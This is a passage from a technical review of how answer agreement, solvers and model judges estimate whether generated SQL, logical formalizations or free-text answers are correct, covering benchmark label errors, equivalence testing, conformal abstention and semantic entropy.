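Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. They checked only the generated queries that had passed the official test, and searched databases with up to five rows per table. Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. CSC-32B dropped from 71.3% to 58.8%, moving from first place to third. Raising the row limit from one to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond three added little.

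The check assumes that the reference query is right, so the lower figures are not simply better estimates of accuracy. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the differences for CSC-32B and blamed the generated query in 26% of cases. The question was ambiguous in 10%, and most of the rest came from a faulty reference query. On 36 questions, the queries from all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference under SpotIt. The reference was at fault in 31 of these and the systems in two.

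One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a protein. The reference query is meant to exclude two normal values with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite, the database system, treats the text `'+-'` as false, so the query doesn't exclude the second value. On BIRD's database, this query and a correct one return the same date of birth, so comparing their results doesn't reveal the mistake.

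Some counterexamples also involve data that would never occur. In a follow-up tool, SpotIt+, Klopfenstein and colleagues looked for unwritten rules in the example databases, such as a fixed list of account types, and used a language model to select the rules that would hold more generally, which left 1,916 of 6,264. CSC-32B's accuracy was 63.4% with these rules and 60.1% without them in the same experiment, so the rules removed about 30% of the drop from the official score.

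The rules that limit which databases the solver searches are difficult to choose. For a question about average incomes above 8,000 and up to 9,000, a generated query correctly excluded 8,000 while the reference query included it. The example database contains only values from 8,110 to 12,541, so the two queries gave the same result in the official test. A rule copied from those values would have excluded 8,000 and hidden the difference, but the language model relaxed it. Although the solver's search is exact, the language model can make mistakes when it helps decide which databases the search covers.

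Zhu and Choi measured how often results match by coincidence while a model is learning. They trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, by rewarding it when its query returned the same result as the reference query on the example database. For an average of 32.8% of the rewarded queries, VeriEQL found another database on which the two queries returned different results. The rate ranged from 28.8% to 38.4% over 300 training steps and did not fall as the model improved.

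In one of Zhu and Choi's examples, the reference query averages the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averages the prices of individual items. The results match because each of that customer's orders contains one item. Zhu and Choi call such matches false positives, but the 32.8% may include pairs of queries that differ only on unrealistic databases. The figure also leaves out pairs that VeriEQL could not analyse in time. Zhu and Choi reduced the reward for refuted queries but did not remove it, partly because the verifier can fail.

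These rates come from comparing a generated query with a reference query, so they do not measure how often two sampled queries return matching results by coincidence. Samples from one model may share more of their structure, or differ only in one condition that has no effect on the results from that database.

### Errors in the reference queries

Reference queries also supply the labels that researchers use to evaluate confidence scores. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found annotation errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a 500-question subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark. These figures include ambiguous questions and incorrect background notes as well as wrong SQL. Zhu and Choi counted SQL corrections separately and found that experts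 had corrected 52.1% of the reference queries in 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set.

Jin and Zhu then corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. One of them, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to first.

Testing on more databases does not remove this problem. Liu and colleagues asked two SQL experts to judge answers from two models on Spider-Realistic, a 508-question version of Spider, without seeing the automatic labels. For XiYan-32B, the experts called 17.7% of the answers that passed the test suite wrong, and only 36.8% of those that failed it. Suppose a score gave 1 to every answer that the experts accepted and 0 to every other. Measured against the suite's labels, its AUROC would be

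$$\frac{1 + 0.823 - 0.632}{2} \approx 0.60$$

where 0.823 and 0.632 are the shares of passing and failing answers that the experts accepted. A score that matched expert judgement perfectly would look barely better than chance.

Labels can also make a score look better than it should when they come from the same database used to form its classes. If a wrong query happens to return the same result as the correct ones on that database, it joins their class and is also labelled correct. Liu and colleagues sampled 50 queries per question from four models and formed classes with either the supplied database or the test suite. In all 16 comparisons, an agreement score looked better when the labels came from the same databases as its classes.

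Using the suite to form classes raised AUROC by about nine points when the suite also supplied the labels. With expert labels, the gain was 7.0 points for one model and 1.5 for the other, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Running queries on several databases may therefore improve confidence scores, but by less than the benchmark suggests. The returned query stayed the same for 97.1% of answers.

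Wrong labels also weaken guarantees about abstention. Liu and colleagues used labels from the supplied database to choose a threshold that should limit wrong answers to 10% of questions. The experts judged that the two models gave wrong answers on 20.0% and 17.2% of questions.

### How well agreement predicts correct SQL

Entezari Maleki and colleagues compared three kinds of agreement on four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5. Execution agreement counts queries that return the same result, embedding agreement groups queries with similar numerical representations, and schema agreement counts queries that use the same tables, columns and values. Execution agreement had the highest AUROC for every model on both benchmarks, ranging from 0.633 to 0.718 on Spider and from 0.665 to 0.763 on BIRD. It exceeded schema agreement by one to six points.

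Another score uses token probabilities, ignoring tokens that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces, and combining the probabilities of equivalent keywords. Multiplying the remaining probabilities gave a higher AUROC than execution agreement in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging them gave the best results on BIRD but did worse than execution agreement on Spider.

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, found much weaker results for execution agreement. Richardson sampled eight queries from GPT-4o-mini for each of 800 BIRD questions and evaluated the query that appeared most often, which was right 45% of the time. The judges in the table are models that received the question, background notes, schema and query, and estimated the probability that the query was correct.

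| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Share of samples with the same text | 0.675 |
| Share with the same query structure | 0.619 |
| Share with the same result | 0.613 |
| Token probabilities of the evaluated query | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

Entezari Maleki and colleagues report 0.763 for execution agreement on BIRD, compared with Richardson's 0.613 with the same model. Much of this gap may come from which queries each study evaluated. Entezari Maleki and colleagues score every sampled query separately, and their breakdown by query length covers about 7,200 queries for BIRD's 1,533 questions. They therefore seem to have evaluated several queries per question, including ones that few other samples matched, which are often wrong and easy to detect. Richardson's task is harder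 and closer to what a user needs, because it concerns only the leading query.

Comparing text did better than comparing results, which is surprising because text comparison counts equivalent queries as different when they are worded differently. One possible reason is that harder questions need longer queries, which can be written in more ways. Text agreement would then be lower on the questions that the model is more likely to get wrong. GPT-4o-mini answered 54% of BIRD's simple questions correctly and 29% of the challenging ones.

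Venkat and Anjali tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, with five samples per question. They measured the share of results that match the one shown to the user, $R_0$:

$$A = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4} \mathbf{1}[R_k \simeq R_0]$$

Semantic entropy does not depend on which answer the system shows. If the classes have sizes 4 and 1, the entropy is the same whether the user sees the majority result or the outlier, but $A$ is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. In practice this difference changed AUROC by less than 0.02, because the system rarely showed an outlier when most of the samples agreed.

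Venkat and Anjali began by auditing a score their company had designed, which combined agreement with checks for problems such as unsupported claims. On BIRD, it had an AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.721 for agreement alone. They then finalized a simpler rule, which combined agreement with a few checks, before generating any Spider answers. On Spider, the simpler rule had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.566 for the original score, which confirmed their main hypothesis. Agreement alone was higher still, at 0.749.

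The Spider test included only 73 wrong answers, below the preset minimum of 100, so the difference between the two agreement scores could easily be chance. At least four of the five results matched for 40 of the 73. A system that accepted every answer with this much agreement would have accepted more than half of the model's mistakes.

### Why can a fallible judge do better?

Comparing SQL results shows whether the samples agree. A judge of correctness instead checks the query against the question. Suppose a model's samples all agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Even if the comparison never makes a mistake, a score based only on whether the samples all agree has an AUROC of $(1 + 0.8 - 0.6)/2 = 0.6$. A judge that misjudges a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.75.

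Richardson's results fit this explanation. GPT-4o's lead over text agreement was larger on simple queries (0.755 against 0.638) than on those with more complex logic (0.763 against 0.690). On simple queries, the generating model often made the same mistake in every sample, while its samples for nested queries visibly disagreed. No threshold on text agreement selected a set of answers with an error rate of 40% or less. Combining all the signals, including judges, made it possible to answer 27% of questions with an error rate of 24%.

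A judge is not always better. Venkat and Anjali asked GPT-5.1 to estimate the probability that its own answers were right, and compared this with agreement:

| Score | BIRD, first run | BIRD, second run | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.749 |
| Judge | 0.715 | 0.689 | 0.805 |
| Average of the two | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.837 |

The labels for these figures came from another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, which may share some of the judge's biases. When Venkat and Anjali instead required the result to match the reference, the judge did worse than agreement in all three runs. These stricter labels have their own bias, because they reject harmless differences such as 0.83 instead of 83%. Averaging the judge and agreement scores gave a higher AUROC than agreement alone under both sets of labels, but the gain was smaller under the strict ones.

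Comparing results can also separate right answers from wrong ones better when the samples come from different models. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each Spider question once. Its result differed from GPT-5.1's on 28% of questions, and GPT-5.1 was right on 81.0% of those, compared with 92.6% overall. Using this comparison to break ties between answers with equal agreement raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800, and by less under the strict labels. The comparison method was the same as before, but Claude did not repeat all of GPT-5.1's mistakes.

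## When do two logical formulas say the same thing?

"Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed" has two readings. Hard work may be a condition for everybody, or only for people who study physics. If $M$, $P$, $H$ and $S$ stand for "studies math", "studies physics", "works hard" and "succeeds", the two readings are

$$A:\ \big((M \lor P) \land H\big) \to S \qquad\quad B:\ \big(M \lor (P \land H)\big) \to S$$

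for every person. A language model that translates the sentence into logic, a task called *autoformalization*, may write A in some samples and B in others.

A solver can tell A and B apart by searching for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. It finds a person who studies math, does not work hard and does not succeed. A is true of this person because they don't meet its condition, but B is false. No case makes A false and B true, because anyone who meets A's condition also meets B's. So B implies A, but A does not imply B. The search covers every possible case, so the result does not depend on the available data, unlike a comparison of SQL results on one database.

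Both readings are grammatical, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either sample is a mistake. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) note that one text can have several valid translations that are not equivalent. The incoherence inequality assumes a single correct answer, so it does not apply to sentences like this one.

### Asking a solver

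Two formulas $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are equivalent if each implies the other. A solver can test both directions at once by looking for a structure in which

$$\neg(\varphi \leftrightarrow \psi)$$

is true. If it proves that there is none, the formulas are equivalent, and if it finds one, they differ. It may also run out of time. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, run this test with the solver Z3 and a limit of three seconds per pair. They compare a model's translation with formulas that a hand-written English grammar derives from the sentence, but the test works equally well on two samples.

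Z3 treats predicates with different names as unrelated. If one sample uses `StudiesMath(x)` and another uses `MathStudent(x)`, the solver finds a structure in which somebody satisfies one but not the other. The samples then end up in different classes even though the two predicates have the same intended meaning. The counterexample makes this false split look like a real difference.

A system therefore has to align the names before it calls the solver. Clark and Katz pair predicates one to one, and only if they take the same number of arguments. The names must also be identical apart from capitals and underscores, or be forms of the same word, such as "saw" and "see". These rules don't cover synonyms, and they never match `StudiesMath(x)` with `Studies(x, math)`, so some false splits remain. Looser rules would risk false merges. If a system could pair names freely, it could turn "all cats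 are animals" into "all animals are cats" by swapping the two predicates, and the solver would report that the formulas are equivalent.

Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, avoid alignment by giving the model a fixed list of predicates and constants to use. This makes samples easy to compare, but every sample will leave out whatever the list cannot express. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, which documents a product that checks chatbot answers against a company's written rules, gives the example of a student who wants to use a fake doctor's note to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the translation may be the same as for a genuine note, and the product may approve the request, though it is likely to warn the developer by listing "fake doctor's note" as untranslated.

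Clark and Katz count a timeout as "don't know", but a timeout can cause a false split in a system that keeps unproven pairs apart. Suppose the true classes have sizes 6, 3 and 1, and the solver fails to connect two halves of the largest class. The largest-class share falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.31 nats. No time limit can rule out false splits, because equivalence in first-order logic is undecidable.

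A prover can fail to show that two formulas are equivalent even when they differ only in spacing. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Isabelle, a proof assistant (software for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking the proofs). The provers used in the paper could not show that "2 divides `4^n`" and "2 divides `4 ^ n`" are equivalent, because the spaces changed the type of number that Isabelle inferred for the 4.

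### Any two theorems are equivalent

A better prover makes fewer false splits, but in mathematics it can also make more false merges. The formulas about students are true in some structures and false in others, because "studies math" can apply to anyone. But symbols such as + and 4 have fixed meanings in a mathematical statement. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both theorems, so each implies the other. A prover can derive the second from the first by ignoring the first and proving the second directly.

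A perfect prover would sort all complete mathematical statements into two classes, true and false, except for those the axioms neither prove nor disprove. With only two classes, semantic entropy could never exceed $\ln 2$, and it would measure only whether the sampled statements have the same truth value.

Li and colleagues try to avoid this by comparing premises with premises and conclusions with conclusions. One of their problems asks for the product of $0.\overline{6}$ and 6, which is 4. A correct translation assumes $x = 2/3$ and $y = 6$ and concludes that $xy = 4$. Another uses $a$ and $b$ instead of $x$ and $y$, so the variables also need aligning, and with five variables there are already 120 ways to pair them. For equations and inequalities, Li and colleagues get round this by adding a variable $\alpha$ for the difference between the two sides:

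$$\left(x = \tfrac{2}{3} \,\land\, y = 6 \,\land\, \alpha = xy - 4\right) \to \alpha = 0$$

The provers then only have to show that the premises of both translations allow the same values of $\alpha$, so the other names no longer matter. This correctly distinguishes a translation that rounds $x$ to 0.66 from one that doesn't round, since rounding makes $\alpha$ equal to $-0.04$.

The statement "4 = 4" falls into the same class as the correct translations because its $\alpha$ is $4 - 4 = 0$, although it keeps nothing of the original problem. By the same definition, $3 \times 5 = 15$ would fall into that class too. Li and colleagues call this *unintended reasoning*. It matters in practice because language models tend to do some of the reasoning while they translate, which produces oversimplified statements like "4 = 4".

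To address this, they have a language model translate each candidate back into English. They then measure the translation's similarity to the original problem by comparing embeddings (numerical representations) of the two texts. "4 = 4" should score poorly because its translation mentions neither the recurring decimal nor the multiplication. The final score gives equal weight to the logarithms of this similarity and of the candidate's class size.

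Li and colleagues tested the method on 400 competition problems from MATH and the 488 olympiad-level problems in miniF2F. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the top-ranked of ten GPT-4 translations was correct.

| How the top translation is chosen | MATH | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ranks the candidates | 37.5 | 32.9 |
| Size of equivalence class | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| Similarity after back-translation | 39.5 | 34.9 |
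| Both scores combined | 45.3 | 43.6 |

The results on MATH are stronger evidence because people graded the translations. On miniF2F, the provers graded them by testing equivalence with a reference statement, so an oversimplified translation could join a large class and also count as correct. Li and colleagues chose the equal weighting after seeing results on MATH, although a fairly wide range of weights worked about as well.

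Stronger provers made little difference. The full set found about 2.3 equivalences per problem on average, compared with 2.1 when limited to two simple proof methods, and accuracy hardly changed. Back-translation is also an imperfect safeguard because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, changing a single symbol can completely change a mathematical statement's meaning but may barely change its embedding.

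### Stricter relations for proof assistants

Later work tries to solve the problem inside the proof assistant by defining a relation stricter than logical equivalence. Lean, another proof assistant, has a built-in candidate called *definitional equality*. Two expressions are definitionally equal if Lean can turn one into the other by computing and replacing terms with their definitions. According to *SemantEq* (2026), $1+1=2$ and $2=2$ are definitionally equal, but $x+y=z$ and $y+x=z$ are not, even though any mathematician would accept them as the same statement. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) adds that $2+1$ and $1+2$ are not definitionally equal as real numbers.

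A test called BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) is meant to fall in between. It assumes one statement, tries to prove the other from it using only a restricted set of steps, and then repeats this in the other direction. The original version used a language model to suggest some of the steps, so its verdict could vary. *ITPEval* (2026) replaces the model with a fixed sequence of proof methods to make the results reproducible.

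The restriction causes many false splits. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, which tries several fixed strategies in each direction. This raised recall, the share of correct formalizations that the test accepts, from 30.9% for a simpler version to 48.3%, so the test still rejected more than half of the correct formalizations.

Restricting the proof steps doesn't fully prevent false merges either. If a statement is easy enough to prove on its own, the restricted steps may prove it without using the other statement. *AIProver* (2026) therefore checks whether either statement is provable alone before it accepts a match. *SemantEq* instead checks which steps the finished proof used.

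These restricted relations also make grouping harder because they may not be transitive. A chain of small changes can connect two very different statements, so merging along the chain would group statements that the restriction was meant to keep apart.

### Agreement on the verdict

Many systems translate text into logic only to get a verdict from a solver, such as whether a conclusion follows. These systems could compare the verdicts instead of the formulas. If Ana studies math and works hard, readings A and B both imply that she succeeds, so samples of A and B agree on the verdict even though the formulas differ. If Ben studies math but doesn't work hard, B implies that he succeeds, while A leaves it open.

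Equivalent formulas always give the same verdict on the same question, so grouping formulas by verdict can merge classes of equivalent formulas but never split them. With the three verdicts "true", "false" and "unknown", the entropy over these groups cannot exceed $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats, however many different formulas the model writes.

Clark and Katz's results suggest how much coarser verdicts are than formulas. They had three small open models translate three sets of reasoning problems, and only 66% to 74% of the translations matched the reference formulas. When they took the first translation of each sentence that a reasoning program could run, the program was right on 85% to 99% of the questions it could answer. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the second leaves out problems with a sentence that never got a usable translation. Still, a wrong translation often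 leads to the right verdict, either because the faulty premise doesn't matter to the question or because a wrong formula can give the right answer to a true-or-false question by luck.

Clark and Katz also tried having the system answer only when every premise and the question matched a formula derived by the grammar. All its answers were then correct, but it answered 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions in the three sets.

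The better comparison depends on whether the formula will be reused. If a chatbot answers one question about Ana and discards the formula, agreement on the verdict is enough. But if a company stores the formula as a rule for future cases, a difference between formulas that doesn't change Ana's verdict may later change Ben's.

AWS's product has several language models independently translate the same question and answer into logical formulas. The confidence score is the percentage of models whose formulas are equivalent. If the score reaches a threshold set by the developer, a solver checks the translation against the company's rules. Otherwise, the product reports that the text is ambiguous and lists at most two competing interpretations, along with situations in which they differ.

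AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) contrasts the product with sampling outputs and promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees". That contrast is misleading because the product's confidence in a translation also comes from repeated outputs. The guarantee covers only the solver's step, and the documentation warns that the translation "may contain errors". A confidence of 1.0 means that all the models' translations agreed, but they can still all be wrong. The announcement also advertises "up to 99% accuracy", a best-case figure that developers can't use to determine how often the models agree on a wrong translation.

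### A guarantee for temporal logic

A system can use labelled examples to measure how often outputs that agree are wrong, and to decide when to abstain. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot instructions translated into temporal logic. It samples five translations and computes the share that fall in the largest class. A language model also translates the formula back into English, and another model scores how well the result matches the instruction. The combined score is the average of the largest-class share and the match score.

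To group the samples, they rewrite each formula in a standard form. In the abstract they call this "exact semantic equivalence", but the rules they list for the benchmark's checker cover only the order of terms and arguments and the way negation combines with "and" and "or". Such rules would not group "eventually, eventually $p$" with "eventually $p$", although the two are equivalent.

They then set the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. From $n$ labelled translations, it picks the loosest threshold for which

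$$\frac{\text{accepted errors} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

On average, the probability that a new translation is both accepted and wrong is then at most $\alpha$, provided new instructions come from the same source as the labelled ones.

On signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities, GPT-5.2 made mistakes in 48% of its translations. With 600 labelled examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold may let through at most 59 errors. The strictest threshold on agreement alone accepts a translation only if all five samples match, but the reported minimum for $\alpha$, 0.2696, implies that even this would let through 161 errors. With agreement alone, the system therefore had to abstain on everything. Overall, 37.5% of the translations with consistent samples were wrong. The combined score accepted 34.7% of the instructions, and its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.655 for agreement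 and 0.634 for back-translation.

The limit applies to all instructions, not just the accepted ones. If a system accepts 34.7% of instructions and 10% of all instructions are accepted errors, 29% of the formulas it passes to the robot are wrong. Instead of rejecting whole formulas, *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds each one through a series of questions. When the first model is uncertain about a question, the system asks a second model and then, if necessary, the user.

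### Ordering formulas by strength

When samples disagree, the correct formula is often in the second-largest class. Hou and colleagues sampled ten translations per problem from a small model they had trained. A translation chosen at random was right 24.1% of the time, and one chosen from the largest class was right 25.9% of the time. The two largest classes included the correct formula for 30.6% of problems, and at least one of the ten translations was right for 31.5%. These percentages would be consistent with a test set of 108 problems, in which case choosing from the largest class would have gained two correct answers over choosing at random.

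*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) chooses between classes by comparing their strength. One formula is stronger than another, as B is than A, if it implies the other but not vice versa. The method is meant for rules that a computer will enforce. A formula that is too strong rejects some acceptable cases, but one that is too weak lets violations through.

In one example, a security rule requires logging for all methods of a web service. Ten candidate formulas fall into equivalence classes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, giving an entropy of 1.28 nats. Let $M$ mean that the service has at least one method and $L$ that every method it has is logged. The largest class contains $M \to L$, and the second-largest contains $M \land L$. They differ only when a service has no methods, which the first formula allows and the second forbids. AWS treats a service with no logging configured as a violation,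 so the largest class is too weak.

The method first has a solver find every pair of classes in which one formula $u$ is stronger than another formula $v$. It then starts from the strongest candidates and tries to move to weaker ones. The cases that $v$ allows and $u$ forbids are given by $v \land \neg u$, and

$$v \equiv u \lor (v \land \neg u)$$

If $u$ already implies the intended rule, $v$ implies it exactly when $v \land \neg u$ does. At each step, a language model therefore only has to judge whether the extra cases, those covered by $v$ but not $u$, comply with the rule as written in English, given some background information. In the logging example, the extra cases are services without methods. The model rejects them, so the search stops at $M \land L$.

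A second search starts from the weakest candidates and finds the strongest ones that the intended rule implies. In the example, it ends at $M \to L$. The difference between the two results is a formula, here $\neg M$, which a developer can use to ask whether a service with no methods is acceptable. Entropy would show that the candidates disagree but would not identify the question to ask.

Acar and Goldweber prove that if the language model never accepts a false step, the first search returns a formula that implies the intended rule, however poor the candidates are. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the result may be stricter than necessary but is still safe. To test the assumption that the model never accepts a false step, they had a solver check 30 steps that the model had accepted. The solver confirmed 22, refuted one and could not decide seven.

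They applied the method to 64 security and safety properties of AWS services. For 20 of these, the candidates fell into more than one class, and an expert judged the formula that each method chose.

| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest class | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
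| A model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row uses the same language model as the entailment graph, so the advantage seems to come from asking the model about small differences between formulas instead of whole formulas. But with only 20 cases, the true rate of unsafe choices could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, even though none occurred.

A larger test on 152 statements did find failures. A language model flagged 13 suspicious choices, and Acar and Goldweber inspected them by hand. In three, the model had accepted a false step. In the other ten, no candidate was strong enough, but the software returned a formula anyway because it doesn't check whether its starting formulas imply the rule. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as abstentions and report that 98% of the choices were safe. Counting them as failures gives 91%, and the true figure may be lower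 because nobody inspected the choices the model did not flag.

For the other 44 of the original 64 properties, all the candidates were equivalent. The graph then has only one class, and the software returns it without querying the language model. The accuracy figures exclude these properties, so they don't measure how often all the candidates shared the same mistake.

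## What is lost when a fallible judge compares free text?

A solver can compare two formulas because the rules of logic fix what each one means. Ordinary prose has no such rules, so another model, the judge, has to decide whether two sampled answers mean the same thing. The judge usually applies the two-way entailment test that Kuhn and colleagues introduced with semantic entropy.

### Two-way entailment, step by step

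The first sampled answer opens the first class. The procedure compares each later answer with the first member of every existing class by running an NLI model twice. In the first run, the model reads the question with the old answer, followed by the question with the new answer, and tests whether the first text entails the second. The second run swaps the two texts. The new answer joins the class if both runs return "entailment", and opens a new class if it matches no existing one.

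Ten answers form 45 pairs, so the procedure needs at most 90 runs of the judge, and only 18 if every answer matches the first. This takes little compute compared with sampling, because the judge is small. Kuhn and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the language model DeBERTa to compare answers from models with up to 30 billion parameters.

The judge reads the question because short answers often mean little without it. "Paris" on its own is not a statement, so it entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." The question can also change whether two answers match. "In Paris" and "in the French capital" are the same answer to "Where is the Louvre?", but only the first answers "In which city do the French have their capital?"

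### Where the test fails

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three pairs of correct answers that the DeBERTa judge separated:

- One answer describes mammals as warm-blooded animals with hair or fur. The other adds "like humans and dogs".
- One answer has heated ice boiling after it becomes water. In the other, it melts into water before boiling.
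- One answer has mitochondria producing energy for cells. The other has them providing energy to cells "in the body".

Only the ice example is clearly a mistake by the judge, since both answers describe the same sequence of events in a different order. In the other two, one answer contains something the other lacks, so entailment fails in one direction. The test therefore separates answers that the user would regard as the same. A better judge would fix false splits caused by mistakes, but not those caused by the strictness of the test.

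Partial answers raise a similar problem. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. The sampled answers include "queen elizabeth ii" and "queen elizabeth". The first entails the second, but the second does not entail the first, so they go in different classes. Merging them would ignore that "queen elizabeth" could mean another queen, while separating them treats them as being as different as "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii".

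Vague answers can also break transitivity. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a rule for comparing dates in which a missing month or day matches anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. As with 10, 11 and 12 earlier, the classes then depend on the order of comparison. Two-way entailment is meant to avoid this by not matching a vague answer with a more specific one, but the problem returns if the judge is slightly too lenient.

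Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classes may depend on the order of comparison. They say this caused no "noticeable problem" because most of the matches they inspected were clear-cut. This is plausible for their data, where the reference answers to trivia questions are mostly single words or short phrases. But they don't report how often a different order would have changed the classes, and longer answers leave more room for near matches.

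In the Canberra example, merging the classes of 6 and 3 lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.33 nats, and splitting the class of 6 in half raises it to 1.31. A false split can also affect the vote. If three of the six Canberra answers add that the city lies inland, and the judge separates them from the other three, each Canberra class only ties with Sydney, and the system may return a wrong answer even though most of the samples were right.

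### Answers of several sentences

The test can fail completely when answers are long. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president during a fictional confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. They sampled 20 responses per simulation, and the average response length ranged from 50 to 120 tokens across models.

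They first grouped the responses by two-way entailment and measured the share of pairs in different classes, which would be 27 of 45, or 0.6, in the Canberra example. In preliminary tests, this share was too high everywhere to reveal differences between models or scenarios. They then loosened the rule to require entailment in only one direction and no contradiction, but this made no visible difference. For most pairs, the judge returned "neutral" in both directions.

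The judge may well have been right. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the models rarely gave two truly equivalent responses, because each response contained its own selection of points. A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose there are six possible recommendations, and a model includes each one independently in 80% of its responses. Two responses treat a given recommendation alike with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so they contain exactly the same recommendations with probability

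$$0.68^6 \approx 0.10$$

Requiring a yes-or-no verdict on the whole response can make a model that is fairly consistent on every point look almost maximally inconsistent overall, even when the judge makes no errors.

### How accurate are the judges?

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples from each of two datasets by hand. Their judge was right on 92.7% of those from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on about 95% of those from CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage. These figures combine false merges and false splits. High accuracy is also easier to reach when most answers match, as they did on CoQA, where ten answers fell into fewer than two classes on average. A judge that called every pair equivalent might have scored well there too.

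The judge's accuracy also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the judge was right on only 61 of 100 comparisons. Raising the temperature to get more varied samples can therefore make them harder to group.

McCabe and colleagues compared judges with one human annotator. They sampled 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and the annotator grouped the answers by meaning. The table gives the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with the annotator about whether the two answers have the same meaning.

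| Method | Questions with several classes | Questions with one class |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model, without the question | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with the question | 84% | 80% |
| Clustering of embeddings, best setting in each column | 82% | 80% |

In the last column, the annotator put all 100 answers in one class, so any pair a model separates is a false split. The NLI model separated 11% of the pairs and GPT-4o-mini separated 20%. If separating 11% of the pairs leaves two classes, the smaller one holds about 6% of the answers, and the entropy is 0.22 nats when it should be zero.

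The NLI model did not see the question but did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, which seems to contradict Kuhn and colleagues' reason for including the question. This may be because McCabe and colleagues asked for complete sentences in their error-detection experiments. Such answers usually repeat enough of the question to be understood alone, while an answer like "Paris." gives the judge less information.

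Chejarla audited the opposite error on answers that eight open models gave in October and November 2026. The baseline was normalised exact match, which ignores capitals, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires identical text. Chejarla also accepted pairs that entailed each other according to a small DeBERTa model. The model compared 297,463 pairs of short answers and merged 9,812. In a random sample of 200 merged pairs, 175 were acceptable (such as "yale" and "yale university"), 9 were debatable and 16 (8%) were clearly wrong. Most of the clear errors involved short proper nouns or similar names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", which are different fruits.

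With 200 pairs, the true rate of clear errors could be between about 5% and 13%, and only one person rated the pairs. The audit also leaves out the pairs that the model kept apart, so it does not show how many paraphrases the model missed.

Adding entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method that Chejarla tested on these short answers by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. For semantic entropy with five samples, AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.808. Wrong merges probably contributed, but Chejarla did not test this. Correct merges may also have contributed, because merging paraphrases removes a useful signal if a model varies its wording more when it is unsure. A larger judge would likely avoid errors like confusing "kiwano" with "kiwi", so the result applies more to small judges and short answers than to entailment in general.

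### The statistical price of a weak judge

If we know how often a judge errs, we can correct for its errors on average, but the corrected estimate is noisier. Yu and Liu (2026) calculate how much accuracy is lost in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, as do Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*. Both papers study the *minimax* error, the error of the best possible method on the distribution of meanings that is hardest for it.

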